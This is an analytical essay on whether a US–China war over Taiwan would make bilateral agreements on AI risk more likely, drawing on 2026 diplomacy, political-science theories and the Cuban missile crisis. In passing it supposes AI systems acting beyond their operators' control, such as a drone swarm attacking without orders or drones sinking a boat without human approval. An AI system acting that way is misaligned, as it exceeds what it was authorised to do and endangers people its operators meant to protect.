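# Whether a war over Taiwan would make US–China agreements on AI risk more likely

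## The question, and what the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as part of its territory. The United States sells Taiwan arms and has for decades declined to say whether it would defend the island, so a conflict there could bring American and Chinese forces into direct combat. The two countries also lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2024 their governments have talked on and off about its dangers. These include AI-driven cyberattacks, the use of AI in weapons and military command, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Both Taiwan and AI came up when the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, received President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued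 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and then urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

The question is whether a war over Taiwan would make a US–China agreement on AI risk more likely. Such an agreement here means any arrangement between the two countries meant to reduce dangers from AI, from a hotline for urgent warnings to limits on training new models that are verified by inspection.

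### Two opposed expectations

People who expect a war to help usually cite the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had agreed on a hotline between their capitals and on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The catalyst thesis generalises from such cases that a severe crisis makes rivals more likely to agree on limiting a shared danger. The argument for Taiwan is that in peacetime, heads of government see an AI disaster as hypothetical but the drawbacks of restraint, such as slower laboratories and foreign inspectors, as concrete. A war could change this, especially if it brought a near miss, an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not. For example, a warning system might report a missile launch that never happened,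 or a drone swarm might attack without orders. On this view, leaders who had lived through such an event would accept safeguards they had been putting off.

The rival thesis is that a war would make agreement less likely. A government that has just lost several thousand sailors will find it hard to compare methods of testing AI models with the other side. China and the United States fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and did not open full diplomatic relations until 1979. War would also raise the military value of AI, so both governments would develop it faster and hide more of their work. Any serious limit needs verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, and this requires access that enemies refuse. Anyone who holds this view will want arrangements in place before a war. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), written for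 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. A believer in the catalyst thesis could accept this advice too, though it conflicts with any plan to wait for a scare.

### What would count as a window

Both theses are about the chance of an agreement, and it is easy to test them wrongly. Suppose the two governments sign a protocol on AI incidents eighteen months after a war ends. This supports the catalyst thesis only if the war made a protocol more likely, and in late 2026 the two governments were already working on something of the kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a protocol within three years is 60 percent in peace and 40 percent if war breaks out. War would then cut the chance by a third, but an agreement would still follow in four cases out of ten,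 and an observer might well credit the war.

A post-crisis window is therefore a limited period after a crisis in which agreement is more likely than it would have been without the crisis. If A stands for the signing of a particular agreement by a particular date, the test is whether

P(A | war) > P(A | no war).

A comparison between war and peace has to count agreements from the start of the war, because in peacetime diplomats would have used those months to negotiate. A burst of diplomacy after a ceasefire may only make up for talks that the fighting interrupted. Likewise, the absence of an agreement after a war does not refute the thesis if peace would not have produced one either.

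### Four forms the war could take

"A war over Taiwan" covers very different events, and they may not all shift the odds of agreement in the same direction.

The mildest scenario is a standoff, in which US and Chinese forces do not fire on each other. Both countries mobilise, their ships and aircraft shadow each other, and leaders issue threats until the crisis ends in a bargain or a retreat. In a blockade or quarantine, Chinese forces stop traffic to Taiwan for weeks or months. A blockade aims to stop all traffic and is traditionally an act of war, whereas a quarantine is selective, and Beijing could present it as law enforcement. In either case, Washington has to decide whether to escort ships through, and people may die in a collision or an exchange of warning shots even though neither side set out to destroy the other's forces. In a short clash, American and Chinese forces fight for days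 or weeks until a ceasefire. A long war lasts many months or years, with heavy losses on both sides and quite possibly strikes on the Chinese mainland and American territory.

The Cuban crisis of 1962, the favourite example of the catalyst thesis, was a standoff, the mildest form of conflict. The US Navy ran what President Kennedy called a quarantine, and a Soviet missile crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, but Washington did not return fire and the two countries' forces never fought a battle. We need other evidence to judge whether the example also applies to a short clash, let alone a long war.

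### Four rungs of agreement

AI risk agreements vary as much as the possible wars over Taiwan do. They can be ranked by how much they require a government to give up.

The least demanding agreements set up alert and communication lines, such as the AI incident channel that the two countries agreed to create in September 2026. A line commits nobody to restraint, and even enemies can use one. Declarations of principle come next, like the one on human control of nuclear weapons that Xi and President Joe Biden made in 2024. The two sides give up little if neither military was planning to do what they renounce, and nobody can check whether they comply. Rules for military AI, such as a ban on weapons that pick out and fire on a crewed ship without a human order, would bind forces in the field. Both militaries would be giving up something real, because a commander who waits for a human decision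 may lose to one who does not.

Verified limits on training, the computing process that produces a new AI model, rank highest. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, gives the example of outside auditors examining every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Andrade thinks this is feasible because perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries do the most advanced work, most of them close to the state, whereas American trade policy had to reach some 50,000 exporters. The small number makes it easier to know whom to summon, but it doesn't give a Chinese laboratory a reason to let auditors trusted by Washington into its data centres, or an American laboratory a reason to admit auditors trusted by Beijing.

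Andrade also argues that the opportunity is shrinking in peacetime, as companies sell access to their models abroad and release versions that anyone can run privately. If that is right and a war interrupts talks for some years, by the time talks resume there may be too many developers for a limit on training to work.

### Agreements before 2026

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised complaints about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

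The one result of that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that a human being, not an AI system, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus describes the statement as brief and non-binding, but says it went further than anything Washington and Beijing had agreed on other shared problems in the previous decade and a half. That is too generous, since the two governments announced climate targets together in 2014 and a commitment against commercial cyber theft in 2015. The statement is also narrow, because it covers only the final decision and leaves both militaries free to use AI in the warning systems and planning that a president would rely on to make it.

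### The dialogue and the incident channel

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the visit had moved the two governments' talks on AI into a more pragmatic framework. On 20 September, after a summer of widely reported incidents with AI systems, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, added that the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips, which Beijing had long wanted to reopen.

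Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

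The name may only reflect Trump's dislike of the phrase "artificial intelligence". But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, yet the Chinese government kept using the old one in the text that recorded the deal. The choice of term could also affect the deal's scope. "Super intelligence" might suggest only the most advanced models, while "AI incidents" could include a fault in a fairly simple targeting program.

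Another item on the Chinese list bears more directly on Taiwan. Alongside eight agreed outcomes, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentions that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw such working-level steps as an attempt to make the relationship's stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Wang's comment appears in the Associated Press report on the summit, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which found no major breakthrough.

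### What came out of Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

There is little written record of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The two sides also agreed, according to Xinhua, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's account contains nothing on military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

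The larger claim comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If the two governments put that in writing, it would be their first rule for military AI. For now it is an official's spoken report of a conversation, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it. Bessent's wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying in one sentence that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another applying the condition only to a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a drone could sink a patrol boat without a human approving the strike, provided that a human had approved the campaign. A week after the interview, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans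 in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not yet announced a separate date for the session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

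### What remains undecided

The two governments have agreed on the purpose of the incident channel, but little else about it is on the public record. Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes reports that in mid-November it was still unspecified who would staff the channel, which incidents a government would have to report, and what either side should do after an alert. Staffing matters because economic officials led the September talks on both sides, and neither government has said whether a warning would reach the military commanders who might otherwise act on the incident. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes summarises, worries that without shared criteria one side could take a technical failure for an attack. That mistake would be easier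 to make and more dangerous during a standoff over Taiwan.

Limits on training are much further off. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's call was general, however, and did not commit China to any inspections.

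The peacetime odds thus differ greatly from one type of agreement to another, so some post-war agreements would be better evidence for the catalyst thesis than others. If an alert line were working a year after a Taiwan war, that would be weak evidence, because the two governments had already agreed to build one. A verified limit on training would be strong evidence, since the record up to December 2026 contains no sign that they were moving toward one.

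## Theories of why fear or war might bring rivals to agree

A war over Taiwan could make an AI risk agreement more likely only by changing what leaders want, what they can get through their own governments, or what each side can find out about the other. Political scientists have described mechanisms of all three kinds, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. They favour different levels of agreement, and some make any agreement less likely.

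### Learning through fear

The American political scientist Joseph Nye argued that governments can learn, meaning that new knowledge gradually changes how they see their interests. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), he compared five areas of the US–Soviet nuclear relationship, including the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them and their spread to other countries. The two governments had learned to different degrees in each.

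Crises can speed up learning in large organisations, which otherwise absorb scattered experience slowly. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, calls learning "lumpy and discontinuous" and argues that a crisis gives officials one dramatic story that helps them organise what they already partly know. A Taiwan war could do this for AI. Reports of misbehaving models are now scattered across separate ministries and laboratories, whereas every senior official would know about a near miss in the Taiwan Strait.

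Nye's history is less encouraging about timing. Washington and Moscow each worked out from their own tests and calculations how destructive a nuclear war would be. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader during the Cuban crisis, recalled that he could not sleep for several days after first learning the facts about nuclear weapons. Yet Nye estimates that more than two decades passed before such parallel beliefs led to formal cooperation, and the two countries' leaders did not jointly declare that nobody could win a nuclear war until 1985. Worries about accidents and crisis management led to the hotline, and then to agreements on nuclear accidents and naval incidents in the early 1970s. The main bilateral agreements on the arms race also did not come until the 1970s. If AI followed the same course, a war would lead to an alert line fairly soon, rules for military AI some years later, and limits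 on training after a decade or more, if at all. A joint declaration of principle might come later still, though Biden and Xi agreed on one in 2024 without a war.

Governments can also learn different things from the same event. Nye notes that a nuclear explosion is unambiguous, whereas an intrusion into a computer network may go unnoticed or be hard to trace. An AI failure in battle could be just as hard to identify. If Beijing knew that its drones had malfunctioned but Washington believed that a Chinese officer had ordered the attack, Washington would draw a lesson about China rather than about AI.

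Michael Cohen, another political scientist, proposes a more specific, psychological mechanism. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) starts from laboratory studies in which people who had seen frightening images accepted less risk in their next choices. The effect depends on feeling partly in control of the danger. People who think they have no control, or complete control, hardly change their behaviour. Cohen argues that leaders in a nuclear crisis usually feel partly in control. They expect destruction within hours or days but believe the right order might still prevent it, and afterwards they avoid whatever policy led to the crisis. Reading about someone else's crisis does not have this effect.

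Cohen's main examples are Khrushchev in 1962, Mao Zedong in 1969 and the Pakistani president Pervez Musharraf in 2002. After fighting on the border, Mao expected a Soviet nuclear strike and feared that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was cover for an attack. China's leaders left the capital, and the country's missile forces went on their highest alert. The talks went ahead, the two governments agreed on measures to prevent further clashes, and China did not attack Soviet positions again. If Cohen is right that leaders have to learn the lesson from personal experience, Xi, who was sixteen in 1969, would have learned little from Mao's fear.

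This mechanism would be most likely to work in a standoff over Taiwan, because both leaders could still call it off. It might not work at all in a war with strikes on the Chinese mainland. Cohen warns that a leader who believes his regime is about to fall will feel he has lost control, and is then most likely to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders could be in that position if they thought losing Taiwan would bring down the Communist Party.

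The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive at best. Cohen concedes that fear is hard to measure, and he infers Musharraf's fear partly from how much space newspapers gave the crisis. The United States was also putting pressure on Pakistan in the same period, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cohen replies that Pakistan made no meaningful concessions to that pressure, which weakens the rival explanation but doesn't show that fear was the cause.

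Even if Cohen is right about all three leaders, the argument does not easily extend to AI. Fear makes people avoid what they think frightened them. After a Taiwan war, leaders would try to avoid another confrontation over Taiwan, but not AI, unless they also believed that an AI system had nearly killed them. A leader who believed this would not need a treaty to order the generals to take AI out of the warning system. He might well also want a declaration that the other side would do the same, or an alert line. Fear seems less likely to make him admit foreign inspectors, since he might see that as another risk.

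### Policy windows

A frightened leader still has to get an agreement through a government. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied how new policies get adopted by interviewing officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think they must act on, and a disaster can push a new one to the top. The solution stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out, often years before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests.

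A policy window opens when the three streams of problems, proposals and politics can be joined. Kingdon found that it seldom stays open for long, because officials move on or feel that they have dealt with the matter. All three streams are necessary. Without a pressing problem, a president has no reason to prioritize AI. If there is a problem but no worked-out proposal, ministers demand action but have nothing to sign. And if the politics are unfavorable, leaders won't adopt even a finished draft.

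A near miss during a Taiwan war would give the two governments a problem to solve, but whether a solution was ready would depend on the type of agreement. An alert line is nearly ready, since the planned AI incident channel mainly lacks working details. Declarations take little drafting. But neither government has proposed a text for rules on military AI or for verified limits on training. A war would therefore speed up agreements that diplomats had already prepared. This gives some support to Kelly and colleagues' advice to build habits of communication before a crisis.

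Kingdon studied one government, but an agreement between two requires a window to be open in both capitals at once. If each capital were open to an AI agreement in one month out of ten, and the openings were independent, they would coincide in one month out of a hundred, or about once every eight years. A shared crisis is one of the few things that could open both windows in the same month, which is the best argument for the catalyst thesis in Kingdon's theory. But the war would also affect the politics stream in each capital, and Washington might be ready to talk while Beijing was purging the generals who had lost.

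Kingdon's theory can explain almost any agreement or failure afterward, because a historian can find either that the three streams met or that one was missing. But it gives no way to tell in advance whether a particular war would help or ruin the political conditions for an agreement, so it works better as a checklist for planners than as a forecast.

### Why inspection can be too revealing

Neither fear nor good timing helps if the two sides cannot safely check each other's compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though doing so could save both sides a great deal of money and leave neither worse off in a dispute. Inspectors with enough access could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation, but the paper argues that states refuse them because inspectors learn more than they came to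 check. For example, someone who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Let t be the probability that the watching state detects a violation. Cheating stops being worthwhile at some minimum level, t_min. There is also a maximum, t_max, above which inspections reveal so much that the watching state would rather use the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep to the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

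t_min ≤ t_max.

If spies and satellites alone can reach t_min, the parties need no inspectors and the upper limit does not matter. This is how Coe and Vaynman explain the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms in 1972, because by then satellites could count missile silos. Their full model runs over many rounds, and they find similar results when both states can arm.

A one-round version with invented numbers shows how the two limits arise. Suppose a ban on very large training runs is worth 4 units to each country, and inspectors catch a violation with probability t. A country that breaks the ban gains 6 more units if it escapes detection and loses the 4 if it is caught. Cheating brings no expected gain if (1 − t) × 6 ≤ t × 4, so t must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that what the inspectors happen to learn is worth 5t units to their own government, which can exploit it only by giving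 up the ban. That government will keep the ban as long as 5t ≤ 4, so t can be at most 0.8. Any inspection system that would catch between 60 and 80 percent of violations meets both conditions.

In a war, both militaries might treat data centres as targets because the computers inside guide drones and analyse satellite images. An auditor who checks a training run may need to know the building's location, chip count and power use. A company might regard these details as commercial secrets in peacetime, but after such a war they would help an enemy plan its next strike. If the value of this information doubles to 10t, t_max falls to 0.4. Both countries may also have learned from the war how much a better model is worth in battle. If the gain from undetected cheating also doubles, to 12, t_min rises to 0.75, and no inspection system can satisfy both conditions.

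According to the catalyst thesis, a near miss might convince both governments that the ban was worth more than they had thought. If its value also doubled, from 4 to 8, t_min would return to 0.6 and t_max to 0.8, and an agreement would be as feasible as before the war. A war would widen the range between t_min and t_max only if it raised the value of the ban proportionally more than it raised the rewards for cheating and spying. That condition would be hard to meet after a war in which AI proved useful.

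Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an example of inspection between governments that remained hostile. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam's fear of a coup. The United States was covertly trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A Chinese or American government that barred auditors from a data centre after a Taiwan war could face the same suspicion, whatever its reason.

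An alert line avoids the problem because a government would gain almost nothing by breaking the agreement. If it stayed silent about an incident, it would be in roughly the same position as if the line did not exist, so t_min is close to zero. The line requires no on-site inspections, and the sender decides what to reveal. Declarations that nobody intends to check also avoid the problem, but rules for military AI do not. Whether a drone waits for a human order depends on its software, which its operators could change quickly, and an inspector who read the code would also learn how the weapon works. War would raise the reward for breaking such a rule and make the code more sensitive.

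The limits on verification can change, though. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. A comparable device for AI chips might help rivals agree to limits on AI training more than greater fear would.

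Soviet political leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspection. They decided that the generals were resisting it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. How dangerous inspection seemed thus depended partly on who led the country, and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken over in 1985.

### Upheaval at home

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to sign arms control agreements when political upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or street unrest, makes one of them harder to read. Vaynman also co-wrote the inspection model, but she set out this theory before the model appeared. The claim is unusual because most political scientists associate uncertainty with conflict.

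A government's willingness to make an agreement depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to have strong incentives to cheat. If it puts the chance at around 10%, the two can rely on informal understandings. If it puts the chance at around 90%, no agreement seems worth the trouble. Upheaval, such as a change of leader in the rival state, makes the government less certain and moves its estimate towards 50% from either end. A government that used to trust its rival will then hedge by putting the understanding in writing, with some light reporting. A government that expected cheating may risk cooperating if it thinks the new leader might have less incentive to cheat than the old one, but only with intrusive monitoring.

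Vaynman's main example of the risky path is the 1987 missile treaty. American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret President Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

China and the United States expect the worst of each other, so they too would have to take the risky path. The theory implies that if a Taiwan war toppled a leader or brought crowds onto the streets, agreements with intrusive verification would become more likely, even though they look the least likely in peacetime. There is less reason to expect an alert line or declaration without monitoring, because a government that expects cheating wants strong monitoring before it takes the risk.

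But each side also learns a good deal about the other from a war. Vaynman's theory requires events that make a government less certain about its rival, and an attack usually makes it more certain and more distrustful. Suppose Washington puts the chance of Chinese cheating at 80 percent in peacetime and 95 percent after a war, and a new leader in Beijing brings its estimate back to 80. The change of leader would only have undone the war's damage, so there would be no post-crisis window for agreement. Upheavals also happen in peacetime, and Trump's term ends in January 2029 whether or not there is a war. Even if a new government were willing to take risks, its rival could still use an inspector's notes to choose targets.

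A war could still lead to agreement. In the doctoral dissertation *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2014) applied the theory to adversaries still competing after a conflict and found that it held there too. Agreement would be more likely if the war ended with new leaders in Washington or Beijing.

### Why war might push rivals apart

War produces anger as well as fear, and anger affects judgment differently. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, psychologists whose research Cohen cites on the effects of fear, found that angry people judge risks to be smaller and accept more of them. A near miss might mainly frighten people, but the sinking of an aircraft carrier would enrage the country that lost it. That anger would probably be strongest in the first months after the war, when the catalyst thesis predicts a window for agreement.

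Leaders would then find it politically harder to compromise. In 1994 James Fearon introduced the term audience costs for the domestic penalty a leader faces for backing down from a public threat. A president who had promised to punish China for its attack could face a similar penalty for inviting Chinese auditors into data centres in Virginia. Xi would have to explain the presence of American auditors to a public that had heard for months about American aggression. Leaders risk these penalties mainly when they make visible concessions. Officials can set up an alert line quietly, and a leader with a reputation for toughness can win support for a deal that would ruin a more conciliatory leader.

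Distrust of promises is harder to overcome. The two militaries plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and if one side attacked soon afterwards, the other would have little reason to trust the next agreement it signed. Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, but an agreement would then depend on inspections, which a war would make more dangerous to accept. Distrust also weakens the alert line, an effect the inspection model leaves out. A government can agree to a line with an enemy it distrusts, but a message that a missile launch was a computer error is useful only if the recipient believes it.

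Leaders can also conclude from a victory that strength worked. In *Learning and foreign policy* (1994), a review of research on whether leaders learn from history, Levy notes how often they have invoked Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. President Truman did so over Korea and the British prime minister Anthony Eden over Suez, and both went to war. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy reconsidered his priorities, while Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, became surer that the United States needed military superiority. If American drones guided by AI sank a Chinese invasion fleet, Washington could conclude that its lead in AI had saved Taiwan, and Beijing that it had to catch up. Both would then have a new reason to refuse limits on AI training. They would have less reason to draw this lesson from a war that ended without a clear winner,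 after a scare that both sides recognised as an accident.

The table shows how a Taiwan war would change the chance of each kind of agreement, compared with peace, if each mechanism acted alone.

| Mechanism | Alert line | Declaration | Rules for military AI | Verified training limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from crises | Higher | Higher, but possibly decades later | Higher after some years | Little change for a decade or more |
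| Fear with partial control | Higher | Higher | Higher if leaders blame AI for the danger | Little change |
| Policy windows | Higher if the politics allow | Higher if the politics allow | Higher only if a draft is ready | Little change without a draft |
| Danger of inspection | Little change | Little change | Lower | Much lower if data centres were targets |
| Upheaval at home | Little change | Little change | Higher, with intrusive monitoring | Higher, with intrusive monitoring |
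| Anger, distrust and faith in strength | Slightly lower | Lower | Lower | Much lower |

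## What the Cuban Missile Crisis did and did not cause

The catalyst thesis rests mainly on the year after October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union had talked for years about limiting nuclear tests and setting up faster communication between their leaders, without agreeing on either. By October 1963 they had a working hotline and a test-ban treaty in force. The crisis deserves much of the credit for the hotline, but its role in the treaty is harder to establish.

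### From October 1962 to October 1963

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval quarantine eight days later, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a review of six decades of scholarship.

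The messages that settled the crisis travelled slowly. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges took as long as seven hours, and Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*, writes that American officials needed more than twelve hours to process one of Khrushchev's letters. Both leaders worked around the delays. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on the radio, and Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text reached him, as he explains at the start of the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). In the same exchange they turned to arms control. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the official American record, quotes Kennedy asking that they give priority to the spread of nuclear weapons and "the great effort for a nuclear test ban".

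On 12 December the United States proposed an emergency communications link between the capitals at the disarmament conference in Geneva. A week later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections for a test ban. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Moscow would allow two or three inspections at most and Washington wanted more, so the talks made little progress that winter. The Soviet Union accepted the emergency link on 5 April 1963. Khrushchev also agreed that spring to receive American and British envoys in Moscow to discuss the test ban.

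Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington, and said that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none. The two governments signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June, and the hotline began working on 30 August. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The envoys, led by the American diplomat Averell Harriman, began work in Moscow on 15 July and had a treaty ten days later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

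### The hotline

Both governments had the idea of a hotline before the crisis. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States put "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government into a draft treaty on general disarmament in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft in July. Both proposals were small parts of vast plans that had little prospect of adoption, and Moscow would not separate its measures from the rest. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* mentions that a presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961 but failed to win over the military or the State Department.

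Before the crisis, Kennedy saw little need for a direct telephone line to Khrushchev. In *The President's News Conference* (1962), a reporter asked him on 23 July whether he was making progress toward one. Kennedy said he had not done that, and that "the problem is not at the present time communications". In his view, the two governments understood each other but disagreed. Three months later he was waiting for letters from Moscow while his generals prepared to bomb Cuba. By December his government was proposing the link as a step the two countries could take without any wider disarmament.

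The Soviet position changed too. Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a hotline had been suggested without success as early as 1958, and that earlier arms control efforts had also failed. According to Miller, Moscow's acceptance of the American proposal in April 1963 surprised people in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. Evidence that a crisis caused an agreement is rarely stronger. The leaders and the proposal were the same before and after the crisis, and during it both leaders had suffered from the slow communication that a hotline would fix. A later scare might have produced a hotline anyway, but probably not by the summer of 1963.

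The hotline carried typed messages by teletype because Kennedy feared that a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments exchanged twenty messages over the line, many of them about a ceasefire. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action, and President Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller also cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the line would not survive a nuclear exchange.

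A standoff over Taiwan could push the US and China to make progress on the AI incident channel, as the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the US and the Soviet Union to set up the hotline. If a warning about a faulty system took nine hours to reach the right commander, both governments would have a strong reason to settle who staffs the channel and whom those staff must alert. In a longer war, the governments might lose the channel or use it mainly for threats.

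### Why the test ban took so long

Work on the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty began years before the missile crisis, and the treaty has more than one possible cause. In the 1950s people in many countries protested against the radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, especially after the American Bravo series of hydrogen bomb tests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* traces the treaty to these protests, though it allows that the crisis may have pushed the leaders to finish it. Moscow first proposed a ban in 1955. Negotiations began in 1958, and the Americans, British and Soviets stopped testing for almost three years while they talked.

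The negotiators could not agree on inspections. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the test site. An underground explosion leaves little to collect, and the tremor it causes can look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union, and the Soviets expected the inspectors to spy, the problem that Coe and Vaynman's model describes. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Russia and captured its pilot alive, and the talks collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency. This crisis pushed apart the same two countries that were negotiating the same treaty, so an argument that uses Cuba as evidence that crises bring rivals together should count it as well.

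A test ban that left out underground tests would not need on-site inspections. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban atmospheric tests without inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, said it would accept only a complete ban, but officials in Washington kept working on the idea. In the essay *Crises as Catalysts*, which argues for the catalyst thesis, Buchleiter credits the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency with helping to draft a limited ban that needed no on-site inspections, citing Senate testimony from the month before the crisis.

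Khrushchev was discussing a similar formula by then. On 29 September 1962, a White House tape recorded Kennedy reading aloud from a letter Khrushchev had sent the day before. The transcript, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (University of Virginia Press), shows that Khrushchev wrote of a treaty banning tests "in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water", together with a moratorium on underground explosions. A U-2 photographed the missiles in Cuba sixteen days after he sent the letter.

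In July 1963, Khrushchev accepted nearly the same terms he had turned down in 1961. He had made a concession on inspections soon after the crisis, but it came to nothing. At his first meeting with Harriman, he ruled out even one inspection and compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The parties could do without inspectors because each could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory.

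The treaty also placed few limits on the weapons laboratories. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute calculates that 54 percent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which was its main purpose, but this also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban.

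The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on an activity that each side can observe from abroad and that neither military badly needs. It isn't obvious what that would be. Satellites may be able to detect a large data centre from its buildings and heat, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

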